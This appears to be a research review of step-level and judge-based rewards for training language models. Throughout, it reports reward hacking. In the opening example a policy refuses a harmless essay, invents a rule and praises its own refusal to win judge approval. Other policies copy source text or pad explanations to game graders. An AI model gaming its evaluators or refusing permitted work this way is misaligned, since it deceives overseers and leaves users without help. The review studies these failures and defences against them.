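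However, high scores did not mean good answers. The team read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them used the same trick. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, citing a "platform policy". It then wrote a line saying the response had ended, called its refusal correct, and made up a rule against writing essays. The judge treated all this as evidence about the answer, even though the answer was a refusal to do a harmless task.

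The trick worked against gpt-oss-120b even after the team rewrote the grading prompt to guard against it. It also worked against GPT-4.1, which compared the policy's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The policy won 89.6 percent of these comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 did. The other two starting policies did worse on the creative-writing part.

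The reasoning judges did not prevent reward hacking. Trained against them, the policy learned an exploit that also worked on the standard, gpt-oss-120b, after 700 to 1,000 updates in which its scores rose only slowly. The judges had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and probably picked up some of its blind spots along with its skill, which would explain why the exploit worked on both. A developer who had used gpt-oss-120b to monitor the run would have seen steady improvement. The run would also have been expensive, since the reasoning judges used 32 GPUs, as many as the team used to train the policy.

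### Judges with no reference answer

Without a known answer, a judge has to rely on other signs of quality. Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents often use judges that check whether an answer is faithful to those documents. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained such systems on word-based measures that take little compute and stand in for the judges' criteria. The policies learned to copy passages from the documents. They stated the right answer themselves on 21 percent of PubMedQA's biomedical questions, down from 51 percent before training. A judge without a reference answer would still rate the copied text as highly faithful.

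This is indirect evidence about judges as rewards, because the policies never trained on a judge's verdicts. But it shows that a judge's criteria can favour bad answers even when the judge applies them properly. The evaluation was also misleading because a widely used faithfulness judge returned no score for 28 to 41 percent of answers from the policies that copied most, so its average excluded those answers.

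Penalizing bad formatting, a common fix, made the copying worse. The copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 in runs that used only the experiment's other fix. Copying did less damage when the policy stated its answer first, because the answer stayed intact and the copied text only added clutter after it.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports a similar result for a policy trained with GRPO on a faithfulness reward. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, while accuracy, the share of answers containing the expected facts, fell from 45.5 to 27.6 percent and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. A penalty on copying reduced it from 38.8 to 11.8 percent, but accuracy fell further, to 20.2 percent, as the policy learned another way to give faithful answers that weren't useful.

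*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhou trained Qwen3 policies on grade-school math problems, using a judge without reference answers to provide the reward. The judge passed a growing share of the policies' answers, but their accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families made the same errors.

A judge's mistakes can also harm a policy that isn't exploiting the judge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or abstain, in 814 runs. When a judge wrongly rewarded one answer, the policy memorised it for that question only. Mistakes about a whole category spread to new questions. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the policy then refused 98 percent of new questions about such capitals. Overall accuracy and abstention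 rates didn't reveal the problem.

### From whole answers to steps

Some of these exploits become easier when the judge grades steps. "Let's solve this problem step by step" deserves a 0 as a whole answer, so a judge would be wrong to approve it. But in PURE's runs it was a first step, and as a first step it contains no error, so even a better judge of correctness would approve it. Such a judge would also approve copying, because a step that restates the problem is always true.

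*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes cases where the judge credits something that stronger judges reject from cases where even a strong judge, following the criteria, prefers a worse response. The harmless opening step with no solution after it is an example of the second kind, because the fault is in the criteria. Unlike a PRM that scores from left to right, a judge can read the complete response before scoring any step and see that no solution follows. This only helps if its instructions tell it to take the missing solution into account when scoring.

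Removing the question helped against empty answers, but it won't work for most step grading because the judge needs the problem to tell whether a step is right. Text aimed at the judge could also do more damage in step grading. If one call grades twenty steps, a made-up rule or a claim in step 2 that "the remaining steps have been verified" could affect eighteen later verdicts. Grading each step in a separate call wouldn't prevent this if the judge still reads the earlier steps. Liu and colleagues found such text only in whole answers, so its effect on step grading is a prediction.

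The lesson from the capitals probably applies here too. For example, if a judge habitually rejects proofs by contradiction, the policy may stop writing them on new problems, and the accuracy of its final answers might hardly change.

Some direct evidence comes from explanations, which are closer to steps than final answers are. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, one deliberately weakened verifier checked whether the facts in an explanation were sufficient to justify a decision. The policy learned to cite everything it could. When it explained why a system had blocked an email containing private data, it named eight features, although only three had contributed to the decision. The weak verifier scored this explanation 1.00, while the exact check scored it 0.55. A step judge that looks only for missing justification would be vulnerable to the same padding.

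Rewarding visible reasoning may also make it less informative to the people overseeing a model. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that reward optimisation can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning directly.

### Keeping the judge ahead

The defence that takes the least compute is to screen responses before the judge grades them. *MEMENTO* (2026), which describes a system for processing long documents, reports frequent hacking of the judge in early experiments. The system now uses simple rules and a separate judge call to check each answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, and an answer that fails gets no credit for correctness. It also uses different judges for evaluation and for the reward. But both are Qwen3 models, so a trick that works on the whole family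 could still inflate the evaluation results.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge. Knowing in advance what the policy might exploit helps them test whether a detection method works. In ordinary training, several biases tend to act at once and are hard to tell apart.

A fixed judge can remain accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses the judge's estimated probability that an answer is right as the reward. The researchers adjusted these probabilities using answers from four other models and did not change the adjustment afterwards. On the answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote during training, the estimates were off by 0.074 on average, about half the error of an ordinary reward read from a judge's token probabilities. The average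 reward also never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The policy improved less than the reward did, partly because some groups of answers gave it almost nothing to learn from. A small policy is also only a mild test of whether a judge can be fooled.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), by Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek, goes furthest in training the judge alongside the policy. It concerns mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. The judge gives each proof a single score, but it has to look for errors and gaps throughout, so the task is close to step grading.

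Experts first scored proofs written by models as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The grader learned by reinforcement to list a proof's problems and then predict the expert's score, with a reward of

1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

The grader can also exploit this reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while reporting errors that aren't there. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported errors are real and justify the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by the result. The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But the second model also measured that quality, so the gain partly reflects the grader learning to write analyses that this model rates highly.

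*R-Align* (2026) applies a related check to judges that compare answers. A second model tests whether the judge's reasons cover the key points of a reference explanation, so a correct verdict isn't enough if the reasons are wrong. The second model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* has no reference explanation and has to check the objections against the proof.

DeepSeek's policy writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward is

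0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the assessment),

where the second score depends on how well the policy's own verdict matches the grader's and on whether its analysis is sound. If the grader gives a proof 0, a policy that admits the proof fails can still earn 0.24, while one that claims it is perfect earns nothing. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the honest assessment earns 0.62 in total and the false claim at most 0.50. Self-praise, which worked so well on gpt-oss-120b, therefore costs the policy reward whenever the grader has spotted the flaw.

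As the policy improves, its mistakes get harder to find, so the grader needs new training data. The team has the grader analyse each new proof many times and uses the second model to check the objections. If the second model confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no objection in any analysis, the proof gets a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced expert labels entirely.

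The resulting model, whose reward came from a judge, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results are strong, but they don't isolate the effect of the training reward, because the model also used a large amount of computing at test time to generate, grade and revise many proofs.

The second model protects mainly against false objections. A policy gains reward from false approvals, and repeating the grading until an analysis detects the flaw protects against those. If each analysis independently has a 10 percent chance of detecting the flaw, at least one of 64 almost certainly will. But if the grader and the policy share a misconception, repetition can't catch it, and the flawed proof enters the next round of training labelled as correct unless experts also read a sample of the approved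 proofs.

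## Step rewards from final answers and programmatic checks

The simplest way to avoid the faults of PRMs and judge models is to use neither and reward only the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). In each update, the policy generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and a program rewarded each response for a correct result and for using the required format. Mathematics answers had to match a known answer, and code had to pass tests. Over 10,400 updates, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without a score for any step.

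### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. *DeepSeek-R1* also states that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek still considers PRMs good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but it dropped them from large-scale reinforcement learning because they added too little for the compute they required.

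DeepSeek published no results from its PRM runs, so outsiders can't judge how little the PRM helped. Its objection about reward hacking has the best independent support, since every PURE run that used only a PRM ended in hacking. But DeepSeek's word "inevitably" is too strong, because training with conditional rewards stayed stable for as long as that team recorded it, and PURE's best policies came from training that combined a PRM with known answers for a tenth of the problems.

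DeepSeek also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, to cover requests that no program can check. It trained the final version of R1 against them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

### What outcome-only training leaves unsolved

A model learns nothing from a final-answer reward when all its attempts fail. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, while larger models improved substantially. Size isn't the only factor, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for its instruction-tuned version.

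Some tasks have no reference answer to compare against. For writing, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred reinforcement learning updates. Software engineering tasks have tests, but these take so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them.

Outcome-only training can also make the written reasoning worse. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on worked solutions to grade-school problems, then trained it with GRPO on final answers. Accuracy rose from 44.6 to 76.0 percent, but the share of responses whose final answer matched the conclusion of their reasoning fell from 82.1 to 62.1 percent.

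Outcome-only rewards were still typical in 2026. Kim and colleagues call them typical, citing R1 and Olmo 3, an open model released in late 2025. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) credits recent progress in mathematics and code largely to verifiable rewards. Both papers describe the field in general rather than particular models trained in 2026. DeepSeek, which developed R1, departed from outcome-only rewards for mathematical proofs and trained DeepSeekMath-V2 against a judge model.

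### Reading step scores from an outcome model

An implicit process reward needs only final-answer labels but still gives every step a score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed. They train the other as an outcome scorer, in which a complete response y has the reward

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

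Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to response y, and β is a scaling constant. Training raises r(y) for responses with a correct answer and lowers it for the others. With the cross-entropy loss, the scorer's estimated probability that a response is correct is 1/(1 + e^(−r(y))).

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the successive parts. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum with one term per step, and that term is the step's score:

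r_t = β log [π(step t | problem and earlier steps) / π_ref(step t | problem and earlier steps)].

In other words, a step's score is the amount by which the log ratio rises or falls across that step.

Suppose a coat costs $40 after a 20 percent discount, and the problem asks for the original price, which is $50. A policy writes three steps. The probabilities below are invented and far higher than the real probabilities of whole steps would be, and β is 1.

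| Step | Trained model | Reference | Ratio | Step score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 is 80 percent of the original price. | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| So the original price is 40 × 1.2 = 48. | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −1.39 | −0.98 |
| The answer is $48. | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | −0.98 |

The reward for the whole response is −0.98, which corresponds to a 27 percent chance of being right. The incorrect step accounts for the entire drop. The last line only repeats the mistake, and it scores 0 because both models give it the same probability.

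The running total also estimates how well the solution is likely to end. Yuan and colleagues prove that after step t it equals

β log E[e^(r(y)/β)],

where E is the average over all the ways the reference model might continue. In the example, suppose the reference writes the wrong second step with probability 0.4 and the right one, dividing 40 by 0.8, with probability 0.6. The trained model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the last line again adds nothing, the complete solutions have ratios of 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Their average is 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 2.25 = 1.5, which is exactly the ratio after step 1. This always works because averaging over the reference's continuations cancels the reference's probabilities and leaves the trained model's, which add up to 1.

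The implicit score therefore estimates the same quantity as rollouts without sampling them. For a fixed set of outcome scores, a very large β gives their average, like a soft Monte Carlo label, and a β near 0 gives the highest score, like a hard label. Yuan and colleagues used 0.05 and suggest that a value between the two extremes could be more accurate than either.

But the theorem concerns the scorer's own rewards and holds for any two language models, even badly trained ones, so it can't show that the scores track real success. Even a scorer that tracked success perfectly would reward invalidly cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, because the answer is correct.

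The main attraction is that the method takes little computing. Yuan and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of about 33,000 problems and checked the final answers. With the cross-entropy loss, collecting the data and training the scorer took about 1/39 of the computing used for their own version of Math-Shepherd. Scoring takes two models instead of one, but leaving out the reference model hardly changed the accuracy of their selections.

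The scorers selected answers about as well as Math-Shepherd did. On MATH-500, averaged over three policies and three response counts, a scorer trained with cross-entropy picked a right answer 48.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.8 percent for Math-Shepherd. A scorer trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, reached 50.4 percent. The original Llama model, which ranked responses by its own probabilities, reached 45.8 percent. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO scorer did not improve it, perhaps because those labels are noisy.

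### PRIME: updating the scorer during training

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), by Cui and colleagues, applies this idea while a policy trains. It has no connection with the benchmark of the same name. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover PRIME, describes an update that works roughly as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to each problem.
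2. A checker marks each final answer right or wrong.
3. The implicit scorer trains on those responses and marks, using cross-entropy.
4. The scorer gives every token a reward, and the algorithm adds up the rewards from each token onwards.
5. The algorithm combines these sums with the outcome rewards, using the average of the other responses as the baseline, and updates the policy.

This largely answers DeepSeek's objection about the cost of new labels. The checker has to mark the answers anyway, so the scorer gets new labels at every update at no extra labelling cost, although training it still takes compute. PURE's PRM, by contrast, was fixed, so it could not adapt when the policy collapsed within about five updates.

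PRIME could also, in principle, resist the "Thank you." exploit. A response normally ends with a special token, and the implicit scorer scores that token separately. Once the checker has marked some empty replies wrong, the scorer can penalise ending a response after "Thank you" without penalising a polite opening.

If a response reaches the right answer through an unsound step that the checker misses, the scorer still learns to favour that response. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME works only for tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome. PRIME therefore can't directly use a graded score, such as one for partial completion.

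### Using a model that has already been trained

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, don't train a scorer at all. They compare two versions of an existing model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. Their score, Progress Advantage, is

β log [π_RL(action | situation) / π_ref(action | situation)].

If the trained version gives an agent's next action a probability of 0.6 and the earlier version gives it 0.2, the log ratio is log 3 = 1.10. If the trained version instead gives it 0.05, the log ratio is −1.39.

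The justification comes from the KL penalty. With that penalty, the best possible policy gives each action the probability

π_ref(action | situation) × e^(A/β),

where A is the action's advantage over what the best policy achieves on average from that situation. Taking logarithms gives the formula for Progress Advantage.

Agents need this version of the argument because a web page or a user's reply can unpredictably improve an agent's chance of success, even when the agent has done nothing well. The log ratio then no longer equals the reward for a step, but Oh and colleagues prove that it still equals the advantage.

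The proof assumes that the trained model is the best possible policy and that the reference is the one used in the penalty. Real training may satisfy neither condition. DeepSeek, for example, replaced R1-Zero's reference with the latest policy every 400 updates, so the final model and the published base model aren't the pair the proof describes. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping has a similar effect in algorithms with no KL penalty. But clipping usually limits how far each update can move the policy from its most recent version, and small changes can add up over thousands of updates.

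The reference model must also be neither too close to the trained model nor too far from it. If it is too far, the ratio mostly reflects general differences in how the two models write. Developers rarely release intermediate versions, so Oh and colleagues used publicly available pairs, such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base model.

They tested the score on five agent benchmarks and four model families. They report that it beat existing reward models at choosing among eight attempts and at predicting whether an attempt would succeed. It found the step where a group of agents went wrong almost as well as a method trained to do so. However, they chose the best way of combining token scores separately for each task, so the results are better than a developer could expect on a new task without labelled examples.

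Training can make a model a better policy without making its probabilities a better score. Of Yuan and colleagues' four main scorers, the only one that became better at solving mathematics problems was the worst at choosing among solutions. The DPO scorer chose best, but its accuracy at solving problems fell from 45.2 to 25.8 percent. They trained their models on fixed responses, not by reinforcement learning, so these results don't refute Progress Advantage.

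### Why implicit scores often miss the wrong step

An implicit scorer is trained only on whether the whole response was right. In the coat example, step scores of −0.33, −0.33 and −0.32 would also add up to −0.98 and give the same loss, but they would spread the blame evenly. If training supplied the correct reward for every possible continuation, the theorem would allow only one set of step scores. With eight responses per problem, many sets fit the data about equally well, and the scorer may learn one that depends on wording.

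According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, implicit rewards can generalise worse than those from a separate scoring layer, possibly because they rely more on superficial features of the tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that reaches a similar conclusion about generalisation.

While developing TIPS, the judge that grades every step but is rewarded only for its verdict on the final answer, Fan, Cong and colleagues measured how well these scorers find errors. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench. EurusPRM is the scorer from the PRIME project, and the last four rows use 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

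| Scorer | Labels used in training | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM, first stage | Final answers | 54.7 | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| EurusPRM, second stage | Final answers, plus labels from a stronger model | 67.0 | 30.7 | 46.6 |
| Implicit PRM | Final answers for 197,000 responses | 56.8 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Untrained judge | None | 64.8 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| TIPS | Final answers for 3,200 responses | 84.6 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
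| TIPS, thinking version | Final answers for 3,200 responses | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |

The implicit PRM scored 22 points lower on ProcessBench than the same model did when asked to check the steps. ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, which puts implicit scorers at some disadvantage because they estimate whether a step helps. This is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since most real mistakes should also lower the chance of success.

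As with other PRMs, selection tests don't reveal the weakness. When choosing among eight responses, the implicit PRM picked a right answer 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for a PRM trained on SCAN's rollout labels. But on ProcessBench, the PRM trained on SCAN's labels scored 61.7, 20 points higher than the implicit PRM.

TIPS uses the same kind of label but has the judge write out its checks before giving a verdict. Training raised the judge model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it reasoned first, but by 0.7 points when Fan, Cong and colleagues had it output only labels. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the larger gain, because ordinary training on final answers made the same model slightly better at the 2026 AIME but left its ProcessBench score at 62.8.

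The team also proves a lower bound on how much information about the steps the written reasoning must contain. In bits, it is

H(outcome) − H_b(error rate) − H(outcome | steps).

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning. The second is the uncertainty left by the judge's mistakes about outcomes, where H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The third is the uncertainty that would remain even with correct labels for every step. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely before any reasoning, the judge is wrong about the outcome 5 percent of the time, and the steps fully determine the outcome. The bound is then 1 − 0.29 − 0 = 0.71 bits.

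Finding the first error takes more information than that. A ten-step solution has eleven possibilities, counting "no error", so identifying the right one can take up to 3.5 bits. The bound shows that the reasoning must contain some information about the steps, but only the experiments show that TIPS can find the incorrect step. Two annotators with PhD-level training also checked 60 of the non-thinking version's judgements. It had located the error correctly in 47 and explained it correctly in 38.

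The improvement requires more computation per response. An implicit PRM scores a response in one pass through each of its two models, while the non-thinking TIPS judge writes about 1,800 tokens. Fan, Cong and colleagues tested TIPS on finding errors and choosing among responses, but not as a training reward. Because TIPS is a judge model, a policy trained against it could learn to exploit errors it misses.

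### Comparing steps with a reference solution

*P2S* gives the policy a more specific target than a right-or-wrong label. Zhong and colleagues designed it for questions with free-text answers, such as reading comprehension and medical questions, where a simple comparison with the known answer may fail. The policy receives the question and its known answer, then writes several explanations. Among the correctly formatted explanations, the method selects the one that makes the known answer most probable as the reference solution.

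The policy's ordinary responses, written without seeing the answer, then get a score at each step. The score measures how much the response so far raises the probability of the rest of the reference solution:

log P(rest of reference | question, steps so far) − log P(rest of reference | question, masked steps).

If the rest of the reference has a probability of 0.08 given the real steps and 0.02 when a mask hides them, the score is log 0.08 − log 0.02 = log 4 ≈ 1.39. Subtracting the masked term keeps a step from scoring well just because the reference contains predictable phrases. The method tries every point in the reference as the start of "the rest" and keeps the highest score, so a response can progress faster or slower than the reference. It scores only the last step directly from the probability of the known answer.

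*P2S* then averages the step scores, giving later steps more weight so that the policy can explore or correct itself early on. The policy therefore gets one reward per response rather than separate credit for each step. In the version that also uses outcome rewards, the average matters only when no valid response to a question is correct. VeriGate similarly uses its PRM only on such problems.

Zhong and colleagues report better results than methods that reward only the probability of the known answer. But their method chooses a reference based on how probable it makes the answer, not on whether its reasoning is sound. A policy that already has the answer can write a persuasive explanation with a gap in it. A sound response that reasons differently may score poorly because it does little to predict the reference's text. A policy might also learn to state a likely answer early, since that could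 make the rest of the reference more probable without justifying the answer.

### Checking the claims within a response

Verifiable Process Supervision, by Kim and colleagues, uses a program to check intermediate claims. To make those claims easy to extract, the team fine-tunes the policy on 10,000 chess positions with analyses written to a template. Each analysis compares three possible moves and gives each move's chance of winning, its likely continuation, and facts such as whether it captures a piece. Because each claim has a fixed form, simple rules can extract it and compare it with the output of a chess engine.

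The reward for a numerical claim falls gradually with the size of the error. A claimed chance of winning gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure and none if it is more than 10 points away. A claim of 82 percent when the engine says 87 therefore earns

1 − (5 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1) = 0.51.

Another check gives credit if the policy's final move is the one it gave the highest chance of winning. A missing claim earns 0, so the policy can't gain by writing a harmless sentence and stopping, as a policy could with PURE's PRM.

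Training gives more weight to the kinds of claim the policy still gets wrong. By update 300, the weight on predicting the continuation had risen to 0.24, while the weight on recognising check had fallen to its minimum of 0.05. As in *P2S*, the algorithm adds everything into one reward per response.

The table shows results for two 8-billion-parameter policies. "Consistent" is the share of responses that chose the move they had rated highest.

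| Policy and training | Best move found | Average error in chance of winning | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, template only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3, then outcome-only GRPO | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3, then Verifiable Process Supervision | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama, template only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama, then outcome-only GRPO | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
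| R1-distilled Llama, then Verifiable Process Supervision | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

The checks preserved the gain in finding the best move and prevented the decline in reasoning. With outcome-only training, the Llama policy contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. The errors in the chance of winning are harder to interpret. A missing claim counts as an error of 100 points, so some of the rise under outcome-only training may come from claims the policy stopped making. Verifiable Process Supervision also trains directly on the qualities measured in the last two columns, so it should do well on them.

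Kim and colleagues therefore also had judge models grade the explanations, and trained another Qwen3 policy with GPT-4o-mini's grades as its reasoning reward. GPT-4o gave the explanations from Verifiable Process Supervision an average of 3.42 out of 5, and those from the policy rewarded by GPT-4o-mini 2.25. The averages from Gemini 3 Flash were 3.50 and 2.65, respectively.

The judge's reward may even have made the policy worse. Both graders gave a Qwen3 policy trained with no reasoning reward 2.71, higher than they gave the policy rewarded by GPT-4o-mini. The rewarded policy's output often read like thinking aloud, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini rewarded self-questioning as if it were careful analysis.

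Judge models still graded this comparison, and their instructions favor the template. Under those instructions, judges give higher clarity marks to explanations that name moves, continuations and chances of winning, which the template requires. The largest gap in GPT-4o's scores was on clarity, at 4.38 against 2.19. The policy rewarded by GPT-4o-mini also writes informally, which suggests that it didn't start from the template. If so, the comparison can't separate the benefit of the checks from the benefit of the format. To test the judges, one person graded 50 explanations and broadly agreed with Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus wasn't one of the two judges used here.

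Compared with outcome-only training on grade-school mathematics, the checks raised the share of correct calculations from 65.8 to 90.5 percent and the share of consistent answers from 62.1 to 88.9 percent. Final-answer accuracy was about the same. But the program tests only whether each calculation gives the stated result. In the coat problem, "40 × 1.2 = 48" would pass even though the right calculation is 40 ÷ 0.8, leaving the final-answer reward to catch the mistake.

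Even in chess, only part of the reward is a fixed check. The reward for the chosen move comes from a 270-million-parameter neural network that estimates the chance of winning, so a policy could in principle exploit the network's errors.

### What each method still needs

| Method | What it depends on | What its score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward | Known answers or tests, and some successful attempts | Unsound steps behind a right answer |
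| Implicit PRM and PRIME | Known answers and a reference model | Which step caused a failure |
| Progress Advantage | Versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning | Progress that the earlier training didn't reward |
| TIPS | Known answers, and a base model that already checks steps well | Errors that the judge can't recognise |
| *P2S* | Known answers, and a policy that can explain them | Sound solutions unlike the reference |
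| Verifiable Process Supervision | A template, and a program or engine that can check its claims | Mistakes outside the checked claims |

None of these methods needs human step labels, and only TIPS grades steps with a judge model. But nearly all need correct answers from an outside source. Progress Advantage uses no labels when it scores a step, but it relies on rewards that the model's developer supplied earlier, during reinforcement learning. Methods that use no known answers have to derive their reward from the model's own probabilities.

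## Step rewards from model probabilities alone

Gadetsky and colleagues train uPRM, an unsupervised process reward model, using a language model's probabilities, without step labels or known answers. Other methods reward a policy for being confident or for giving its most common answer. In each case the reward comes from a model that can be wrong, and these methods have no outside source to check it against.

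### Scoring a possible first error

uPRM's training signal comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The prompt tells this model to act as a strict judge of mathematical reasoning and to answer each step with "+" or "−". The model never writes these marks itself. The method inserts them and looks up how probable the model finds each one.

A three-step solution has four candidates for the first error: step 1, step 2, step 3 or none. To score candidate j, the method puts "+" after every step before j and "−" after step j, then adds the log-probabilities of the marks:

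S(j) = log p_1(+) + … + log p_(j−1)(+) + log p_j(−).

For "no error", every mark is "+". The two probabilities at each step are rescaled to add up to 1.

In the coat problem, the second step wrongly multiplies 40 by 1.2 to get 48. Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.3 after step 2 and, if the first two marks were "+", 0.8 after step 3.

| Candidate first error | Marks | Score S(j) | e^S(j) |
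|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | −2.30 | 0.100 |
| Step 2 | + − | −0.46 | 0.630 |
| Step 3 | + + − | −2.92 | 0.054 |
| None | + + + | −1.53 | 0.216 |

Step 2 has the highest score. The last column adds up to 1 because it lists the model's probability for each possible location of the first error. The judge used as the baseline for uPRM picks the highest score for each solution separately.

The PRM learns a probability p(j) for each candidate. Training maximises the average of S(j) under p plus γ times the entropy of p, which measures how evenly p spreads over the candidates. For one solution scored by itself, the best p is proportional to e^(S(j)/γ). With γ = 1, the PRM would match the judge's probabilities and give step 2 a probability of 0.63. With γ = 3, it would give step 2 a probability of 0.37, and with γ near 0, the probability would be almost 1. In all three cases, the PRM would rank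 the candidates in the same order as the judge.

### Scoring several solutions together

To improve on the judge, Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions together. They join the labelled solutions into one text, so the labels on earlier solutions act as worked examples when the model scores later ones. A set of labels that follows a consistent standard should therefore score higher than a set that doesn't.

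Labels can also be consistently wrong. The joint score became spuriously high when every solution was marked wrong at its first step, or when all were marked as having no error. The team added a penalty that applies once these two kinds of label make up more than about 75 percent of the batch, with longer solutions counting slightly more. The entropy term gives further protection. The team set γ to 3. With γ = 1, the PRM's predictions became nearly certain by update 400, and with γ = 9 they stayed nearly uniform.

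The PRM starts from the same 14-billion-parameter model and, once trained, processes one solution at a time like any other PRM. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs. Training a PRM on PRM800K's human labels, with the same model and solutions, took 4.25 hours.

uPRM therefore absorbs the judge without abolishing it. Gadetsky and colleagues themselves describe their score as a form of LLM-as-a-judge. If Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reliably accepts a false theorem, the joint score contains nothing to correct it. Human labels also had an indirect influence. uPRM trained on PRM800K's solutions without their labels, but Lightman and colleagues had picked many of those solutions using a PRM trained on earlier human labels.

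### Finding errors and choosing answers

On ProcessBench, uPRM did better than its own judge on every part.

| Part | First errors found, judge | First errors found, uPRM | Correct solutions passed, judge | Correct solutions passed, uPRM | F1, judge | F1, uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37% | 44% | 75% | 89% | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 33% | 41% | 61% | 72% | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 22% | 35% | 46% | 55% | 29.4 | 42.7 |
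| Omni-MATH | 19% | 34% | 44% | 48% | 26.6 | 39.8 |

Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring for the gain, but the table compares a trained PRM with an untrained judge, so some of the gain may come from training itself. The judge is also weak. uPRM's average F1 is about 48, compared with 56.5 for the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K labels, and 63.8 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct when prompted to reason.

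uPRM looks much stronger at choosing among eight responses. It picked a right answer 60.1 percent of the time, and its human-labelled counterpart 60.0 percent. But selection again hardly separates the PRMs. All ten in this comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8, including the Qwen team's released PRM, which does far better than uPRM on ProcessBench.

Selection helped more when the policy was weak. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averaged 14.6 percent with one response per problem and 31.7 percent with 256. A tree search guided by uPRM beat choosing the most common answer by 6.9 points for this policy, but it made results worse for larger policies.

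### Training policies against uPRM

Gadetsky and colleagues then trained three Qwen2.5 policies with PURE's code. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench over up to three runs. "Both" means PRM scores on every problem plus known answers for 10 percent of them.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 47.7% | 52.6% | 43.2% |
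| Human-labelled PRM | Collapsed | Collapsed | 45.8% |
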